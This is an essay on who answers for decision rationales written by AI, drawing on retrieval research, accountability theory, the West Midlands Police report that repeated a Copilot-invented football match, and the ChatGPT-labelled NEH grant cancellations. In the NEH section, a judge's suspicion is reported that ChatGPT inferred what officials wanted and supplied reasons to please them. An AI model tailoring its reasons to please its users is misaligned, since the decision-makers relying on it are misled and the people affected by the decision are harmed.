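# Who answers for reasons written by AI: summaries, rankings and rationales in organisational decisions

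## What it means to own a decision's reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a pile of documents into a summary, a ranked list of options or a set of reasons for choosing one of them. Companies, government departments, police forces and courts now act on such texts. Organisations have long had somebody sign the written reasons for a decision or recommendation, known as its rationale. When AI writes the rationale, the person who signs it often cannot say where the evidence came from, what was left out or how much each piece counted. This makes it unclear who has to answer for the reasoning if it turns out to be bad.

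In an invented but ordinary example of the problem, a university manager has to decide whether to renew a contract with the firm that maintains the fire doors. The file holds four hundred documents: invoices, inspection reports, complaints, emails and legal advice. A colleague runs them through a language model, which produces a four-page recommendation to renew. The colleague cuts it to one page and the manager approves it. She is the approver, the person whose authorisation turns a recommendation into the organisation's decision. One inspection report in the file shows that the firm skipped two mandatory checks, but the one-page version leaves this out.

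### How a document drops out

The inspection report could have been lost at five points, starting with the search. In many office systems, software cuts the documents into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question and gives the model only the top few. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a test on four Indian regulatory documents, over 98 per cent of the needed evidence survived the cutting on average, and the losses seemed to come mostly from the ranking. Inspection reports are full of tables, and where the answer was in a table, a standard keyword search got only 56 per cent of the evidence into its first five passages.

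Readers can't tell from an AI's answer alone that its search missed something, because every sentence can still be true to its sources. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research assistant that reports a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the main news story, but misses the new economic projections and recorded dissents in the same archive. To measure the problem, the researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, ran three search methods over 171,000 documents and took the top 500 results of each. An auditing program then searched for topics missing from the original answer. Of the relevant documents that the audit found, 21.2 per cent appeared in none of the three lists, and human judges thought that roughly four in five of a sample of these added something new. Those questions were very broad, with about 490 relevant documents each. On questions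 that needed only two to four documents, the share missing from all three lists fell to between 2.5 and 10 per cent. The fire-door question is probably narrow, but a single missing document can decide it.

The model also reads only a small part of what the search finds. According to *Covering the Unseen* (2026), a typical pipeline finds about 200 candidate passages and gives the model about five, so the model would not see an inspection report ranked sixth. Giving it more passages helps only up to a point. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), going from two passages to five raised the share of questions for which the model had the right passage from 73 to 83 per cent, but answer quality peaked at three passages and then declined. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) suggests that the bigger loss is in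 finding the evidence. On one benchmark, systems had sufficient evidence for only 19 to 45 per cent of questions, and answered 80 to 90 per cent of those correctly. These tests dealt with the memory of AI agents, not with company files, and the percentages will not carry over. Still, they are a reason to worry first about whether the search gives the model the evidence it needs.

The instruction can also bias the result, even if the software works correctly. A colleague who types "summarise the case for renewal" has already favoured renewal, and one who asks for "the main cost considerations" has given safety less weight. While generating the text, the model may omit a passage it received, or reduce "skipped two mandatory checks" to "some minor issues". When the colleague cuts four pages to one, the summary may also lose a condition on which the recommendation depended. Losing conditions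 in this way is central to the theory that Hill (2026) sets out in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*.

This route involves both evidence selection, which determines what material reaches the output, and evidence weighting, which determines how much each piece counts towards the conclusion. The search software, the reading limit, the author of the instruction, the model and the colleague all influenced these steps, but the manager did not.

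### Summaries, rankings and rationales

An approver misses different things depending on the kind of text she is reading. In a summary, she misses what was left out. Many systems attach source references, which link a statement to the passage that supports it. She can use these to check every sentence in the summary, but they don't help her find omissions.

Researchers have tried to automate this check, with modest success. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) swaps one fact in the source for a plausible alternative ("three quarters" becomes "two thirds") and leaves the summary as it is. It then compares the probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the original source with the probability given the altered one. The probability should drop clearly if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't. On 80 matched pairs of summaries,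 the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 across four models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best rival method scored 0.64. But part of the signal came only from changes in wording, and after a correction for this the scores fell to about 0.6. A more basic limit is that somebody has to name the fact to be tested, and a manager who knew to ask about the skipped checks would not need the tool.

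*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, partly fills that gap. It counts a sentence as omitted if the summary should cover it but does not, and it learns what a summary should cover from clinicians' past summaries. That works where a profession has a large archive of good examples. Few organisations have such an archive for fire-door contracts or for most other management decisions.

A ranking does not show how its criteria were weighted. If the model had listed five maintenance firms in order of merit, the manager would see which came first, but not whether price counted for twice as much as safety. On a traditional scoring sheet, the weights are numbers that somebody wrote down and can defend. A language model may produce a ranking without using any such numbers. Hill notes that an executive may know which model produced a ranking and still be unable to tell which assumptions changed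 the order.

A rationale consists of reasons, but it may not fix either trouble, because those reasons may not be what moved the system's output. An unfaithful rationale may cite the price when the leaning instruction determined the result, and a reader cannot tell from the page whether the rationale is faithful. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points to a cause in the design of language models: one can describe what a model tends to favour, but it is hard to say why it produced a particular sentence. In practice, the manager's single page is likely to combine a summary, a ranking and a rationale.

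### Answering to somebody

Later writers about AI have built on the definition of accountability in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information, though no forum has to punish anybody. The consequences may also come from elsewhere, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Accountability therefore takes more than publishing documents, which no particular forum has to examine, or giving orders in advance, which doesn't require anyone to explain their conduct.

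Suppose that after a fire the university's auditor asks the manager why she renewed the contract. She can inform the auditor by handing over the page. The auditor then asks why the inspection report did not count against the firm, but she did not know the report existed. She can explain that a colleague prepared the page and that she signed it because it looked sound, but she cannot justify its conclusion. A person owns a decision's reasons when she can answer this kind of follow-up question before a forum, such as the auditor, that can act on a bad answer.

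Owning a decision's reasons is different from having authority, legal liability or moral responsibility, and Hill also separates these three from one another. Authority is permission to commit the organisation. Liability depends on the institution and the law of the country. Moral responsibility may depend on what a person knew and controlled. In the fire-door case, the manager had the authority, the university may owe the damages, and the colleague who wrote a leading instruction may deserve some of the blame.

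A forum that faces so many contributors has what Bovens, following earlier work, calls the problem of many hands. He lists four ways of dealing with it. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can make the head of the organisation take the blame for everyone. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt and appropriate only for small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this individual approach far more adequate morally, but it is the hardest for the forum, which has to find out who did what. For AI-written reasons, the forum has to reconstruct from records how the evidence was selected and weighted. If nobody kept the search results and the instruction, it can hardly do this, and holding the organisation or the person who signed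 to account is easier.

### Nobody, or the nearest person

Philosophers have worried for two decades that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could know about and control. An operating manual passes control from maker to user by stating how the machine will behave, but it can't do this for a machine that keeps learning in use. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had altered its own settings. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

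Matthias considers having a human expert check each output of a system that looks for cancer cells in biopsies. He rejects this obvious remedy because the system is meant for places that have no expert. In the fire-door case, by contrast, a competent person could have checked the output before the decision was made. She didn't know what was in the file, but she could have found out.

So the gap in its original form fits office decisions badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four gaps that fit better. Matthias described only one of these, the gap in culpability. Another opens when people can no longer explain their own reasons to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient what a diagnosis rests on. The manager facing the auditor is in the same position. A third arises when public bodies cannot explain their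 decisions to citizens, and the last when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies can produce gaps even without machine learning.

Not everyone accepts that there is a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the debate into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a bad thing. The deflationists look right that ordinary organisations can find somebody to hold to account, since the university has rules and somebody signed. But finding that person does not supply the missing explanation. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue, against the deflationists, that some arrangements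 of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They allow that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. An organisation that chose its own workflow can usually make such a change.

The other danger is that the wrong person answers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system that others designed and controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Its leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does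 not deny that the operators made errors, but she objects that the headlines left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

A manager with a one-page summary resembles an operator with a misleading gauge, except that the manager could have opened the file, while the operators had only minutes, with alarms sounding and no other instrument to consult. How far she is a scapegoat depends on whether she had the time, access and skill to check, and whether anybody expected her to. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for being responsible on paper without the authority to intervene. Their evidence for it is thin, with three passages from the literature and three from interviews, but the idea is easy to recognise.

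### What AI adds to an old arrangement

Hill notes that executives have always relied on briefings, that analysts and advisers separated making a judgement from approving it long before language models, and that caveats got lost then too. An AI system adds volume, speed and an appearance of completeness. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposal for managing mixed teams of people and AI, observes that a twenty-page report takes seconds to generate and hours to validate. He also argues that polished text receives less scrutiny than it should. He gives no measurements for either claim and has not yet tested the framework in the field.

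The loss of an author may matter more. A manager who distrusts a human briefing can ask the analyst what she left out and why. In Bovens's chain of command, every middle manager is an actor towards those above and a forum for those below, so questions can pass down the chain to whoever did the reading. When a language model did the reading, they stop one step short of it. A manager can put the question to the model, but the reply is more generated text, and the model faces no consequences if the reply is wrong. Hill distinguishes producing an explanation on request from holding a position in which one answers for it.

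AI could make it easier to record how a reason was produced, because an organisation can file the search results, the instruction and each draft, whereas it cannot file an analyst's train of thought. People choose, before anything goes wrong, whether to keep these records.

Five questions keep these matters apart in any actual case:

1. Who selected the evidence?
2. Who weighted it?
3. Who signed?
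4. Who could have checked, given the time, the access and the skill they had?
5. Who had to answer for the reasoning, and to which forum?

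## The Birmingham police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League, a European competition. No visiting fans attended because the city's Safety Advisory Group had decided three weeks earlier that they should get no tickets. The group, through which the police and other bodies advise the council on safety certificates for sports grounds, relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The force's written report to the group cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place. The reference to this match was false output from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

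Three public bodies have since looked into how the force reached its advice, so there are dates for most of the steps.

### From a search to a police report

For a large event, British police appoint a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to turn it into a plan and bronze commanders to carry out parts of it. In a letter to MPs dated 15 January 2026, Craig Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable, described how the false match moved through this structure. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The answer reached the silver commander by email the same day and went into the silver plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager included it in a briefing to the first gold meeting. Five weeks later it appeared in the written report, which the advisory group discussed on 24 October.

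The false statement gave a competition, a stage and a date, 9 November 2023, so anyone with a fixture list could have disproved it. Had the match been real, the obvious next step would have been to ask London's Metropolitan Police how the visiting fans had behaved. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing before the MPs who oversee policing. One of them, Paul Kohler, asked Guildford why nobody had done this, and Guildford replied that the item was irrelevant. The error probably survived because nobody needed the match for anything and so had no reason to check it, and with each new document it looked more like something the police knew.

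The force had a procedure for validating intelligence but did not fully follow it for this report. Sir Andy Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, inspected police forces for the government. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), he told the Home Secretary that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The normal procedure would have made somebody responsible for asking where each statement came from, though it might not have caught the false match, since the intelligence manager had introduced it.

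### Three explanations to Parliament

Guildford first had to explain the match to MPs at a hearing on 1 December 2025. He had ordered a review of the report beforehand and already knew that the match was false. He said the match came from "social media scraping". When Kohler suggested that the force had done an AI search, he answered "No, not at all", and added that the mistake had no material impact on the document.

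He gave the committee a different explanation on 6 January 2026, saying "We do not use AI." In a longer extract published by the news site JOE, he said that a football officer would usually search a national system of intelligence reports on previous games, but this time the search found nothing relevant, so "they basically Googled" it. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI tools in preparing the report. But another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

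Guildford gave the third explanation in a letter of 12 January, which The Jewish Chronicle quoted. He wrote that he and Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara had believed until the previous Friday that the match came only from Google. He now knew that it came from Copilot, and he apologised. His letter three days later mentioned two searches, one on Google by the football officer and one on Copilot by the intelligence manager. The explanation of 6 January therefore described a real search, but the error came from the Copilot search.

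The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published in February, concludes that Guildford did not intentionally mislead the committee. Its members saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford or O'Hara about it. But MPs had asked Guildford about the use of AI five weeks before 6 January, by which date people inside the force had disclosed it. The committee criticised the failure to find out as showing "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

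If the committee is right, Guildford, the head of the police force, gave Parliament two sincere but wrong explanations of a sentence in his force's report. An internal review had found that the sentence was false but had not identified where it came from. Guildford learned its origin only while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection.

The origin of the false statement mattered because anything else that came from Copilot needed checking too. On 1 December Guildford treated the match as one bad item in a document of eight or nine pages and stood by the rest, but he could only be confident of that if he knew how the bad item had got in. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam, on which the force's case largely rested, had also come from a Copilot query.

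### The errors about Amsterdam

There was serious disorder around Maccabi's match against the Dutch club Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. West Midlands Police at first planned to admit Maccabi's fans to Birmingham. On 1 October 2025, one of its chief inspectors held a video meeting with Dutch police commanders. The force changed its position after that meeting and a review of official Dutch reports.

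Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report of 24 October. The false match is the first, and the other seven concern Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence for this; Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
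| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
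| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke objects that the force exaggerated the disorder and the Maccabi fans' part in it, though he does not dispute that the disorder was significant or that some fans targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the fans look more dangerous or the policing harder, a pattern one would not expect from random mistakes.

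Cooke attributes only the false match to AI. Two explanations have been given for the figure of 5,000 officers, and both attribute it to human error. Guildford told MPs that the silver commander had assumed this total for the three or four days of the event. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in the meeting, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, had gone to Amsterdam to study the disorder. He told the committee that one inflated count of fans combined the 50 to 70 who had clashed with taxi drivers with 400 people in a casino whom another group was waiting to ambush.

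The claim about the river is the most telling because it presents the victim as the attacker. The official Dutch reports identified the two correctly. The force had assessed those reports during its planning but gave them too little weight, so a better search would not have helped.

The exact number of errors that came from Copilot is still unknown. The Home Affairs Committee does not identify the AI-generated claims about Amsterdam one by one. Guildford had told MPs that the Dutch commanders described people being thrown into the river. Cooke could not establish what the commanders had said, because nobody recorded the meeting and the accounts of it differ. The chief inspector took handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days after the meeting and did not keep the originals. A false claim about Amsterdam could therefore have come from the Dutch police, from a misunderstanding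 of what they said, from Copilot or from a careless reading of the official reports.

### Whether Copilot caused the ban

The advisory group decided on 16 October to give the visiting fans no tickets. It learned of the false match only from the written report, eight days later, so the match cannot have persuaded it. Before deciding, the group heard two oral briefings from the police, on 7 and 16 October. Cooke reviewed recordings of both and found no material errors in the silver commander's first briefing. The second did not repeat the errors that were by then in writing.

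AI may still have had some influence before the decision. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, because somebody had challenged the proposal to exclude away fans. The gold commander replied by letter the next day, claiming that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in this letter came from an AI search. Cooke adds that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend, even if they left them out of the briefing.

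After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October. Its chair said that it would use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and had asked for information robust enough for this. The report was thus a rationale written after the decision, for a group that was supposed to be deciding again. An MP asked Mann whether the facts had changed slightly to fit the decision, and he agreed that they had.

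Both inquiries put much of the blame on human selection. Cooke found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The committee agreed, and concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban". The evidence for this includes what the force left out as well as what it got wrong:

- It had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but its evidence to the group focused heavily on the risk from the visitors.
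- It spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.
- It consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jews. It did not consult local Jewish representatives until after it had made its recommendation.

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, went further, telling MPs that the force had "sought only the evidence to support their desired position", Black Country Radio reported. But Cooke thought that the force had wanted to accommodate the visitors at first, and he found no sign that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. The committee found no evidence of a conspiracy but could not rule out that political pressure had played a part.

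The Copilot search took place on 5 September, almost a month before the meeting with the Dutch police, when the force still expected to admit the fans. The false statement was harmless in itself, since it described a match and no violence. Neither fact fits the claim that the force was looking for reasons to ban the fans. Bias may help to explain why nobody questioned the report as a whole, but it doesn't explain why Copilot invented a match or why an officer believed it.

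The force would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot. It gave great weight to the Dutch commanders' remark that they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police later confirmed the remark but said it referred to the confrontation between both sides. Officers also feared a repeat of the disorder that fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had caused in Birmingham in 2023. As far as the dates show, Copilot mostly added false detail to a case people were already making.

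The force also did not need AI to give reasons that differed from its real ones. The recording of the meeting on 16 October shows that the group weighed a range of risks, including protest and wider public safety. Afterwards the police explained the ban to the media mainly by citing the behaviour of Maccabi's fans. In a video for the officers on duty, the silver commander told them that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". The force told Cooke that it had left other factors out of a press release to avoid raising local tension. Cooke judged the imbalance in its communications careless rather than deliberate, but anyone who had only the public explanation would have misunderstood the reasons for the ban.

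### Who has answered so far

The chief constable, Guildford, answered first. On 14 January 2026, the day of Cooke's letter, Mahmood said that she had no confidence in him. He retired two days later, complaining of a "political and media frenzy". Only Simon Foster, the region's elected police and crime commissioner, could have dismissed him. According to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, Foster did not use that power and said that Guildford had acted with honour. Foster referred Guildford to the police watchdog three days after he retired. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reports that Guildford left with almost £60,000.

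In Bovens's terms, Guildford, as head of the organisation, took the blame for everyone. His departure is weak evidence about the penalty for relying on AI, because he was also criticised for the errors about Amsterdam, the treatment of Birmingham's Jews and the force's public statements.

The watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is attempting the harder task of judging each person's contribution. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. Its investigators had by then examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The notice sets out separate allegations:

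- Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report.
- A senior officer who took a leading part in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate and may have misrepresented some information.
- The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.
- Two other senior officers are under investigation over their oversight of the operation or the report, and over a lack of balance towards Maccabi's fans.

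The IOPC sees an indication of possible gross misconduct, the more serious category, by the officer who led the compiling, the member of staff and Guildford. These are allegations. When it published the notice, the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and it stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

The notice also describes the report of 24 October as the briefing that "underpinned" the ban. This fits poorly with Cooke's dates, unless "underpinned" refers to the second consideration of the ban rather than the original decision. The difference matters for the people under investigation, because a false statement that led to a ban is a worse failure of care than one made afterwards to defend it.

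The member of staff could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a sentence that several more senior people passed along. So far this has not happened, since the investigation also covers the people who compiled and oversaw the report. However, the committee's list of witnesses includes nobody from Microsoft.

Changes to the system have been slower. The committee wanted the government to consider whether advisory groups need more guidance on how hard to challenge the police. In September 2026 the inspectorate called on the government to review public safety arrangements at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

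In answer to the five questions, police officers and the intelligence manager selected the evidence, and Copilot supplied one invented match and an unknown number of claims about Amsterdam. The commanders made most of the decisions about how much weight to give the evidence. The silver commander wrote the report and the most senior level of the force approved it, but the chair of the advisory group sent the advice to Aston Villa, and the council was ultimately responsible for the decision. Foster used this division of roles to argue that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police".

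The force could have checked the match in minutes, and the advisory group could have compared the claims about Amsterdam with the public record. Cooke, however, thought the police had pressed their case so hard that the group's members had little choice. Guildford had to answer to the committee and the Home Secretary, and the IOPC will decide whether he and the other four have a disciplinary case to answer.

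## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's reasons

In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants from the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), together worth over $100 million, received near-identical letters ending their funding. The NEH is the federal agency that funds research and teaching in subjects such as history and philosophy. The letters carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but two officials from outside the agency had drawn up the list of grants to cancel, partly using one-sentence reasons that one of them had obtained from ChatGPT.

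Some of the grant holders and their associations sued, so the forum was a court, which could make the government hand over its files. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also question the officials under oath. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She decided the case without a trial because she found the important facts beyond dispute.

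### How the officials chose the grants

The NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Expert panels read the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of 26 private citizens reviews it and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the terms.

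In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to include historically excluded groups. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

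On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to the agency from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

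Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as not applicable. He submitted the short descriptions from the NEH's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual reply of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

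He and Cavanaugh read none of the applications or the NEH's own assessments. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description and size, and whether any of the money was unspent. He thought the descriptions were thorough enough.

### What the prompt left out

One of the grants was for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT's output classed the anthology as DEI because it explored these writers' engagement with the Holocaust and highlighted "themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience". This describes the book accurately but hardly justifies cancelling the grant, since it doesn't explain what is wrong with those themes or why they should outweigh the value of the work.

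The prompt had no place for such an explanation. Because of the words "at all", the faintest connection counted as much as a central one, whereas the staff's ratings had separated low from high. A reply of 120 characters, or about twenty words, leaves little room for opposing considerations, and most of these were missing from the input anyway. ChatGPT did not have the expert panels' opinions of the project, any information about whether the recipient had kept to the terms, or the consequences of stopping halfway. Two of the plaintiffs say the NEH had required them to take leave from their university jobs.

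Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A connection with diversity could therefore count in a project's favour under the statute, but Fox and Cavanaugh treated it only as a reason to cancel a grant.

Without a definition, ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a wide range of projects. It answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the digitisation of old Boston Pops recordings. It also said "Yes" to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only repeated the description and added "#DEI".

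Two grants for discussion programmes about war come close to a controlled comparison. One programme covered Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it would recognise their contributions. The other brought veterans and serving soldiers in West Texas together to read war literature, and ChatGPT's output was "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concludes that the difference was race. The two descriptions also differed in other ways, but it is hard to see how those would matter to a question about DEI.

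McMahon also suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the loose question alone could explain many of the odd results. Nobody established whether the explanations matched what produced the output.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's outputs affected which grants were cancelled. A "Yes" was enough to get a grant cancelled, since Cavanaugh agreed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, but a "No" did not protect a grant. Of the grants awarded under Biden, only about 40 survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that had been labelled as DEI, which leaves several hundred that the officials cancelled without the label. She found that they cancelled these because the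 previous administration had awarded them, and McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate".

McMahon writes that DEI was the only basis for cancelling the 1,057 grants, but elsewhere she treats the date of the award as a ground for cancelling every grant in the case. If the date was enough, most of the 1,057 would probably have been cancelled without ChatGPT, and its main contribution was to fill in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

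### The name on the letters

McDonald received the spreadsheets containing that column, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He could still see that some of the reasons were bad, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the column showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

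The day before, Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and asked him to let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff then wrote the letters and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. McDonald said that he had not typed the signature and presumably "the people at DOGE" had.

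McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been "the final decider". The government took the same position, which it needed because the law gives the chair power over grants. McMahon did not believe it, and called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". She relied on McDonald's own email, the lists Fox had prepared, and messages in which other NEH officials told grant holders that DOGE had cancelled their awards.

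McMahon also held McDonald's ignorance against him. Lawyers asked him why the officials had kept one project on the American Revolution and cancelled others like it, and he had no idea. She wrote that a decision-maker who cannot explain such choices "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority".

As a general rule, this would apply to many other decisions. The university manager who renewed the fire-door contract could not explain her decision either, yet she had the authority to make it. But nobody had overruled her, whereas Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation. McDonald's inability to explain the list supported other evidence that somebody else had decided, but it would have proved much less on its own.

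### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants, and a presidential order could not substitute for that authority. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory, but in McMahon's view Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions.

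The second ground was free speech under the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decide what kinds of work to fund. But NEH grants pay for what scholars and writers have to say, and McMahon held that the First Amendment barred the government from taking the money back because it disliked their viewpoint or associated them with Biden. Whether a project had anything to do with DEI did not matter, because the officials had acted on their belief that it did.

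The third was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The officials had cancelled grants on the basis of race, ethnicity, religion, sex and sexual orientation, which the government may do only with an exceptionally strong justification. It cited merit and the reduction of waste, but McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the merits of any projects.

She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The ruling does not award damages, and grant holders who want a court to order payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not yet clear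 whether the government planned to appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases lists *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* as ongoing.

### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued in part that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the law could not distinguish between the two. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the test for each grant. Fox had then copied the explanations word for word into his lists. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had read a "Yes", disagreed with it and spared the grant.

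She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. Courts punish such lawyers, and most of the lawyers accept the punishment.

On equal protection, McMahon went further, holding that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are its own "for constitutional purposes". This includes criteria that came from the model rather than the prompt. Fox's prompt did not mention race, religion or sex, but hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations did. For example, ChatGPT classed a grant for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an atrocity against Black people in the years after the American Civil War, as DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights.

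The facts made this an easy case, however. Fox testified that he agreed with the output on the Colfax documentary because the project was "focused on a singular race". He also admitted doing nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating. An official who approved a list without noticing the pattern could at least argue that the discrimination was unintended. McMahon did not have to address that argument, because she treated the labels as explicit classifications by race. A case would be harder if a neutral instruction produced a skewed list without explanations that revealed the bias.

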